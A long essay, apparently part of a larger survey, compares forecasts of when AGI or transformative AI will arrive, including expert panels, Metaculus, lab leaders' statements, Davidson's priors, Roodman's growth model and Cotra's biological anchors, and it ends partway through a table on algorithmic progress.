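The Wave 8 question on AGI will resolve by what the panelists later say, which saves the institute from testing an AI system in every office occupation. But a forecaster who expects AGI in 2035, and expects skeptics on the panel to deny it until 2040, should answer 2040. The institute has planned the panel only through 2028, so unless it extends the panel or assembles a new one, nobody will hold the vote that most of these forecasts are about.

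The institute initially misreported the results of an earlier LEAP question of this type. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported the 23% as the probability experts gave the rapid scenario, but it was their forecast of the share of panelists who would choose it.

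In November 2025, critics pointed out two mistakes. Panelists would be choosing the nearest of three descriptions, so a vote for "rapid" wouldn't mean that everything in that description had come true. Also, a share of votes isn't a probability. One expert might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist votes "rapid", and otherwise expect no such votes. Another might be certain that 23% of panelists will vote "rapid". Both would answer 23%, but the second sees no chance that even a majority will vote "rapid". Readers can't tell from the average answer how many experts hold each view.

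The institute corrected its wording and now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The Wave 8 question asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. This avoids the second mistake because the answer is an actual probability, although it is still about how the panel will vote.

Something similar can happen with other findings when a long report becomes a short post. A footnote in the Wave 8 summary describes the AGI target as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the 90th-percentile professional in the main text. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary of Wave 5, on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions,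 so it has a stake in that question. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that it is still unknown how far that skill extends to less ordinary ones.

Objective criteria cause a different problem by excluding near matches. In Wave 9 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Such a strict rule helps prevent biased scoring, but many people would have said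 the forecast event had more or less happened.

### Metaculus and other platforms

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and change them at any time. Many of the AGI dates that people quote come from two of its questions. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). A weakly general system must do things that a typical college graduate finds easy. The news site The Decoder gives the examples of solving the math section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must do all the tasks and be able to explain how it works.

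*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets a harder target. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, and meet further requirements, such as assembling a model car in a robotics test. The 2022 tournament's "advanced AI" lies between the two Metaculus targets in difficulty.

The latest medians, from between July and October 2026, are September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. Half the probability for the general system falls between March 2028 and October 2036. These dates have moved a good deal:

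| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | | Metaculus |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

A much larger shift was already under way by the table's first date. The Decoder reported that the median forecast for weakly general AI fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. It had already reached 2028 by October 2022. Forecasts can also change by months within a few weeks. Longterm Wiki recorded a median for general AI of April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and September 2032 on 15 March. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts on questions like these have dropped overall from about 50 years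 away to about five.

A median forecast can move later simply because time has passed and the event hasn't happened, without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. In December 2024, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. It hadn't arrived by late October 2025, which ruled out the earliest 25% of that forecast. If their views were otherwise unchanged, their new median would have been the old 62.5% point, or about May 2028 by linear interpolation. The actual median that month was October 2027, so they had, if anything, become slightly more optimistic. The same correction explains only about half of the three-year delay in the median for general AI during 2025. The rest looks like a real change of mind, which forecasters later reversed.

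Forecasters put the weakly general system about two years away in December 2024, in October 2025 and again in June 2026. AI improved a great deal over that time, so the criteria may partly explain why the expected date kept moving back. To meet them, someone has to build or choose a single system, run every test on it and announce the result, and AI companies have little reason to try their systems on a video game from 1984. The forecasts therefore depend partly on whether anyone will run the tests and report the results.

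Different Metaculus questions also attract different people. About 1,900 users have forecast the arrival of general AI, but only 357 have forecast the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Their median is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence around January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Metaculus dates may therefore not form one coherent forecast, although adding medians is only a rough method and the robotics test may delay the general system.

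Manifold, a market where users bet mostly with play money, has a copy of the harder question under the same title, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In December 2025 it gave an expected date of 2036. That is a mean, which a few very late dates can pull well past the median, so Manifold may disagree with Metaculus less than it seems to. Other Manifold markets use a looser test, under which AGI can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". *Forecasting AGI* prefers this test because it is closer to what people mean by AGI, even though it leaves more to the judgment of whoever resolves the market.

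In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record, estimated a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Linear interpolation between these figures gives a median of about 2042. The group defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who can consult experts. Less than three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The definitions differ, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but neither fact easily explains a thirtyfold difference between two groups of proven forecasters.

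Samotsvety's members weren't sure they had chosen the right event to forecast. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, one of them objects that AI could threaten human survival without first meeting the group's definition of AGI. On this view, a clearer question might be when world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of its previous annual high. This question is about a physical effect of AI, so it avoids arguments over what counts as intelligence, but the effect might come too late to serve as a warning.

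### What AI company leaders predict

Leaders of AI companies mostly give earlier dates than the expert panel. The LEAP organizers compared their first results with several public statements:

| Date of statement | Who | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI likely to be more intelligent than any individual person before 2026, and possibly more than everyone by 2027 or 2028 |
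| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI "probably" during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| August 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years", possibly at the lower end |

In August 2025, Musk replied that a forecast of AI and robots replacing all jobs by 2030 was "about right". Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey gave a similar milestone, the full automation of labor, a 50% chance of happening by 2116.

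Hassabis has since moved closer to the others. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that by October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, so in late 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year his range had been three to five years, though news outlets disagree about what he said and when. By his demanding definition, AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing a system by training it only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

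Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds can achieve, including new scientific theories and symphonies. In The Decoder's *DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He would accept that a system had reached minimal AGI if it passed a broad set of typical human tasks and teams of people with full access to it then failed to find a weakness in months of trying.

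The Decoder gives Legg's earlier forecast as a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance that it arrives before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. This may still be a less aggressive forecast than Hassabis's. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and Legg's earlier estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI still holds, full AGI comes between late 2030 and late 2033, at least a year after the end of Hassabis's range. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the critic Gary Marcus objects to Legg's lower bar of typical human performance, calling it a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from how the two of them had discussed AGI a year earlier.

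Definitions therefore explain part of the difference between Legg's forecast and that of the LEAP experts, whose AGI has to outperform 90th-percentile professionals. They explain less of the difference between the experts' forecast and Hassabis's. The experts' medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, ten years after the end of his range. LEAP's requirements on cost, commercial release and the panel's agreement must account for some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

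Company leaders have seen models and research plans that outsiders have not. They also have an incentive to predict that AGI is close, because the prospect helps them attract investors, customers and recruits. Few of them attach probabilities to their dates, though Legg does. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, though they also count some lab leaders among the "credible forecasters".

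LEAP has so far found little sign that people in the industry expect faster progress than other experts do, as they should if inside knowledge were the main reason for the leaders' early dates. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on its early questions, 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance alone. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at the five leading companies the institute named, and few of those are likely to know as much as a chief executive. The leaders' short-range forecasts have also been more accurate than their incentives might suggest. Todd found that over the past 18 months they had been only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

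## Estimates from base rates and long-run growth

The forecasts so far come from people who follow AI closely and have opinions about how it works. A forecaster who takes the "outside view" sets such opinions aside, treats AGI as one more ambitious project and looks at how long similar projects took. Tom Davidson and David Roodman, both then at Open Philanthropy, each made an influential forecast of this kind. Davidson counts the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build AGI, and Roodman extrapolates the growth of the world economy.

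### From Laplace's rule to Davidson's prior

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year they hear only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asks what this person should believe about when AGI will arrive. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

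The simplest estimate uses Laplace's rule of succession, the "1 in n + 2" formula that Critch and Krueger applied to natural extinction. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and before the first trial every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. There were 64 years without AGI between 1956 and 2020, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

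Davidson thinks this is far too high. Before any failures, the rule gives the founders of AI a 50% chance of succeeding within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

His solution starts from the "2" in n + 2, which acts like two imaginary observations made before research began, one a success and one a failure. Davidson keeps the imaginary success but allows any number v of imaginary failures. The first-trial probability is then 1/(1 + v), and after n real failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1 + v + n). The chance of failure in that year is (v + n)/(v + n + 1), in the year after it is (v + n + 1)/(v + n + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together for m years, nearly everything cancels and leaves (v + n)/(v + n + m). The chance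 of success within m years is therefore:

m / (v + n + m)

With v = 1, the formula is Laplace's rule. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300, so v is 299. After 64 failed years, the chance for the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failed years, and the chance for the following ten is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%.

The number v is also the median waiting time at the start, so this prior gives AGI an even chance, as of 1956, of arriving within 299 years. Seventy years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Decades of failure therefore can't by themselves justify giving AGI only a 1% chance of arriving by 2036. Under this formula, an estimate that low requires a median waiting time, as of 1956, of around 1,500 years.

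People have arguably been trying to automate their work since civilization began, and starting the count in 5000 BC cuts the estimate from 4.2% to 0.2%. It rises back to about 3% when Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, because ancient technology advanced so slowly that all the years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones.

### Choosing what to compare AGI with

Almost everything depends on the 1/300. Davidson bases it on four groups of comparable cases, or "reference classes":

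| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
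| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The best data are for the conjectures, which AI Impacts had studied, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. Davidson lists 11 scientific and technological achievements in the class he considers most relevant, with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 are successes, and he uses his judgment to adjust for the missing failures. He favors a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. For the ten years after 2026, the same range gives a 0.9% to 5.6% chance.

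The formula for the semi-informative prior doesn't really need a clear-cut "first trial" in AI research. Davidson chooses v to match the chance of success over a long period, such as 25% in a century, and dividing that century into months or decades makes no difference. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, calls the prior useless because there is no such trial to assign a probability to. The objection is stronger against the 25%, because nobody has a sample of AGI projects to estimate it from, and Davidson describes all his arguments for the number as fairly weak.

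### Counting researchers and computing power

This formula counts a year in which a few dozen people work on AI the same as a year in which tens of thousands do. Davidson therefore tries a version in which a trial is a 1% increase in all the AI research ever done. He assumes the 1/300 already reflects a typical field, which grows at 4.3% a year, and estimates from the number of published papers that AI research grows at about 11%. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 failed years then count as about 159 and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

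In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson gets 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. The $100 million figure was soon out of date, since OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Davidson's central estimate for this version is higher, at 15%, partly because he gives weight to variants that start counting trials very recently and so include few failures.

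To combine the versions, he gives each a 30% weight and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight toward the versions that made the failures up to 2020 less surprising.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for one year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. No system met his definition by then, so 4.6% better reflects what his 2021 inputs imply now. The drop is this large because his model put over two-fifths of its 16-year probability into the first five years. Davidson acknowledges this as a weakness, since the AI systems of 2020 were clearly a long way from AGI.

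### A prior that ignores progress

The calendar-year formula depends only on v, n and m, so its estimate doesn't change with what AI systems can do. At the end of 2020 it gave a 2.68% chance of AGI within ten years. At the end of 2026, after ChatGPT and later advances, it gives 2.64%, the same figure it would give if AI had not improved at all since 2020. Counting researchers or computing power instead of years helps only a little, because both measure effort rather than results.

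The missing information can also point toward later dates. Davidson considers a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. If he assumes only that at least one is still missing, the 4.2% estimate rises slightly, to between 5% and 7%. But if three are known to be missing after 64 years of attempts, even Laplace's generous rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, and all three together a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Information about how much work remains, which Davidson deliberately leaves out, can therefore affect the estimate more than any of the choices he has to make.

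He defends the prior as a starting point, which people should then adjust for other evidence. The 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is odds of about 1 to 37. If someone thinks recent AI progress is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives in that decade as in one where it doesn't, their odds become 10 to 37, or a 21% chance. To reach 50%, they would need evidence that is 37 times as likely in the first world as in the second. If they started from a first-trial probability of 1/100, a ratio of 17 would be enough.

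This is a reasonable defense, and it makes the prior useful for checking how strong the evidence must be to justify a confident forecast of short timelines. But people who disagree about timelines probably disagree mostly about that multiplier, and Davidson's framework offers no way to estimate it. Someone who starts from the computing-power version also risks double counting if they treat growth in computing power as new evidence, because the prior already includes it.

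### Roodman's model of economic growth

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are rough guesses, but overall, the economy grew faster as it became larger.

His explanation is that everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a plow. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy adds four units of each input in the next generation, which brings each to 6 and output to 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold and then ninefold. If technology stayed at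 one unit, output would double each generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Output that keeps accelerating in this way reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's figures imply that output on his fitted curve is roughly proportional to 1/(2047 − t)^1.8, where t is the year. Each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 10 years, the next two take 6.8 and 4.6 years, and the infinite series adds up to about 31 years.

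Roodman added random shocks to the model to represent events like the Black Death, hoping they would make infinity avoidable. The median date for reaching infinity was still 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching it was 1 in 10^69. Such certainty about something impossible is a good reason to distrust the model, and Roodman doesn't take its prediction literally either. The calculation accounts for random events and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

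He also checked the model by fitting it only to the data from before each date and comparing its prediction with what happened next. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the model predicted, and growth since 1990 has been slower. The fitted curve implies growth of about 7% a year in 2019, but the actual average since 2000 was under 4%. Restarting the same type of curve in 2019 from that slower rate moves the date when it reaches infinity from 2047 to around 2068.

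### A doomsday date that has passed

The date predicted by an older forecast of this kind has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a similar curve to about 2,000 years of population estimates, and it reached an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, gives the paper's own margin of error as five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed the forecast and expected social, biological or ecological limits to stop the growth.

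It is still a fair test of extrapolating such a curve. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that on this curve it should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. The real population stayed fairly close to the curve for three decades after publication, until about 1993, then fell behind because people chose to have fewer children, a change that wasn't in the data. Roodman's curve, by contrast, was already rising too fast when he published it.

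For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Falling birth rates weakened this loop. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses this to explain why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, although world growth accelerated over the previous 10,000. AI could restart the loop if extra output paid for more AI systems that did research. That is a good reason to take seriously what Davidson calls explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for it to happen.

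But the model can't predict when AI will restart the loop, because its curve assumes that the loop is still running. Treating 2047 as a forecast for transformative AI would therefore assume the answer. An explosion in growth also wouldn't have to last. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman adds natural resources to the model. Output then no longer becomes infinite, and rapid growth can end in collapse.

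### Epoch's comparison of the models

The research organization Epoch AI reviewed five models that give explicit dates, not including Roodman's. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and methods were to be essentially right. Some of the models take the "inside view", meaning they use details of how AI might be built. The forecasts are for AGI or transformative AI, and the definitions vary between models.

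| Model | View | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors | Inside | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Outside | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Outside | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | Outside | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |

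Cotra's model compares the computing power needed to train AI with the computation done by brains and by evolution. The phase transitions model uses the number of times the economy doubled between earlier shifts to much faster growth. The insights-based model estimates what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made and assumes the rest will come at a steady rate. The brain emulation model estimates when people will be able to scan a human brain and run it on a computer.

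The outside-view models give later dates mainly because they assign a large probability to AGI being centuries away. Epoch thinks this probability reflects futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs, whereas the inside-view models extrapolate inputs that people already understand. Epoch also combined five judgment-based forecasts, including those from Metaculus and Samotsvety, and got a median of 2045, earlier than any of the models. Epoch could not tell whether the forecasters knew things that the models leave out or accepted a model like Cotra's and used different inputs.

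The weighted average of the five models has a median of 2089, but this depends heavily on who chooses the weights. The staff member who most favored biological anchors gave them 83% of the weight, which implies about a 41% chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2050. The one who least favored them gave them 14%, which implies about a 16% chance.

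## Estimates from the computing power AI might need

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model tries to measure how far AI still is from being transformative, which Davidson deliberately left out of his prior. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), and then when somebody would be able to pay for it. Epoch's staff gave her model the most weight of the five they compared.

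Forecasters had been comparing computers with brains for decades. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and motion, because he knew roughly how much computing power a robot needs to do the same. He scaled that up to the whole brain and got about 10^13 operations per second, which he expected a supercomputer to reach by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used 10^16 operations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure well before 2010, but nobody knew what program to run on them. His estimate was for running a mind and didn't include the computing power needed to produce one.

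### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing power needed to train TAI, using roughly Karnofsky's short definition of the term. Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to the report that she treated computing power as a key bottleneck. This let her replace a vague question about AI with one about a measurable quantity, the number of operations in a training run.

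Nobody knows how many operations are enough, so she took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from data points lasting seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with data points lasting hours to days | 30% |
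| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with data points lasting up to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and long data points | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10^41 operations | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors suggests | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the number of operations a brain performs in 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. At about 10^15 operations per second, the total is 10^24. OpenAI's GPT-3 had already used about 10^23 operations in 2020 without being close to transformative, and machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cotra therefore raised the median for this anchor to about 10^28 operations.

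The three neural network anchors receive most of the weight in the forecast. In these, the computation needed for training is the product of three numbers: the operations the network performs per second of experience, the length of each data point in seconds, and the number of data points. The length of each data point, called the "horizon", is how much experience it takes to judge whether the network did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, while running a company might not give any for years. Suppose a network performs 10^16 operations per second and needs 10^15 data points. If each lasts a second, training takes 10^31 operations. If each lasts an hour, it takes about 4 × 10^34, and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10^38.

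Together, the anchors give a very wide distribution centered around 10^35 operations, roughly twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above GPT-3.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then forecast that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She also expected developers to be willing to spend $1 billion on one training run by 2025, and that amount to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

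If training an advanced AI required 10^35 operations, it would have cost about $10^18 in 2020, when a dollar bought roughly 10^17 operations. That is more than ten thousand times the world's annual output. On Cotra's assumptions, by 2048 hardware is about 2,400 times cheaper, and algorithms that improve by 30% a year have reduced the number of operations needed about 1,600-fold. The training run would then be affordable, at around $270 billion, which is probably less than 1% of the American economy by that time.

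Repeating this for every possible requirement gives the full forecast, which according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* was a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The forecast estimates when someone could afford the training run, and Cotra assumed that someone would then carry it out.

Cotra's estimates depend heavily on her forecasts for hardware, algorithms and spending. In Hadshar's analysis of the 2022 tournament, replacing those forecasts with the tournament's, while keeping Cotra's compute requirements, lowered the chance of TAI by 2050 from 46% to about 20%, and by 2100 from 78% to 61%, because the participants expected slower progress than Cotra did. Progress has so far been faster than she expected, so the change made the model less accurate.

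Cotra, by contrast, moved her median earlier, to 2040, in 2022. This was partly because she had come to think AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and that training it might not require very long data points. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guesses that her timelines are even shorter now.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

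The best-known criticism of these estimates is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk. He argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses, just as people couldn't have predicted the date of the first airplane from how much energy a bird uses. He also expects researchers to discover methods that make the calculation irrelevant, as has happened in AI before. Finally, he thinks that even when people can predict that something will happen, they can almost never predict when until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

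Karnofsky had called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew of for TAI on his blog Cold Takes. He replied to criticisms of it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreeing with many of the specific points. But he argued that if training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, TAI should arrive at the latest around when that becomes affordable, and that any cleverer method would only bring it forward.

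Yudkowsky had anticipated this defense in the essay, part of which is an imagined conversation with Open Philanthropy. He argued that if the calculation gives a rough upper limit, its middle value can't also be the best guess, because everything it leaves out points to an earlier date. This seems right, so a reader who accepts Karnofsky's defense should expect TAI earlier than 2052. But the limit is itself uncertain, since nobody has shown that a brain-sized network trained in this way would be transformative.

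Other critics focused on the inputs. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly repackaged an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and remarked in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress depended on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also considered the model overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for quantities such as the halving times.

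Alexander thinks that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected has occurred, because progress since 2020 has come from larger training runs and measurable gains in efficiency. But Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods couldn't deliver AGI until the 2050s, people would find better ones first, and his conclusion that 2052 was too late looks correct. Yudkowsky may deserve more credit than Alexander gives him, because enough small discoveries can throw off a forecast as much as one big one, and algorithms have improved far more than Cotra allowed for.

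The strangeness of the anchors turned out to matter less. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He also argues that measurements of the tasks AI can complete have ruled out a horizon of seconds. That doesn't seem to follow, because the measurements track how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of experience in each training data point. Language models learned mostly by predicting the next word, a very short horizon, and can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this is evidence for her short-horizon anchor, under which TAI needs less computing power.

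### Epoch's direct approach

In Epoch AI's *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu estimate the computing power required without using biology. They imagine a judge who reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a language model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs. If the judge still can't tell after reading a text as long as a scientific paper, the model can write papers like those of human scientists, and could presumably do that part of their work.

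How much text the judge needs depends on the model's "loss", which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people are unpredictable. If d is the model's loss in excess of this minimum, then d is also the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge. A judge who wants to be right with odds of 10 to 1 needs about ln(10)/d tokens, or 2.3/d.

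Experiments show how d falls as training compute grows. In the formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 for DeepMind's Chinchilla model, 6 × 10^23 operations give a d of about 0.24, so the judge needs only ten tokens. Halving d takes about 90 times as much compute. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, d has to fall to 0.00023, which requires about 3 × 10^43 operations, even more than the evolution anchor.

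But human judges are far from ideal. If a person needs fifty times as much text as an ideal judge, d has to fall only to 0.0115, which takes about 2 × 10^32 operations. The factor of fifty is a guess, and it lowers the requirement by eleven orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu include a similar factor, which they also have to estimate largely by judgment. So the direct approach uses a more relevant measurement than the doubtful analogy it replaces, but its answer is hardly less uncertain.

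They treat the result as an upper limit, since an AI could do useful research without being able to imitate a scientist perfectly. Evidence from 2026 supports this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that the loss of a pretrained model doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. According to figures he published, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against o3's 149. The test settings varied, so small differences in score may mean little, but a method that infers ability from loss alone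 will miss whatever reinforcement learning adds.

### How fast algorithms improve

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. The price of hardware would have improved 11-fold over the same period at the traditional pace of Moore's law.

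Cotra assumed slower progress than this for TAI because researchers can work directly on a narrow test like image classification, but nobody could yet measure how much computing power it takes to train a transformative model. She acknowledged that this part was weak, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score C for each model, and related it to the model's training compute F:

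C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much extra compute raises a model's score, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers measured k by comparing models of different sizes that a single developer had trained in the same way. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about six a year, or e^(0.297/0.168).

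This figure is very uncertain, mostly because of k. If extra compute helps less, algorithms must account for more of the progress. The first two LLaMA families imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, and the third implies a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the range is from no gain to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the third result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

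Small differences in the yearly rate become enormous over the six years since Cotra's report:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over six years | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, on average | 1.3× | 5× | 0.7 |
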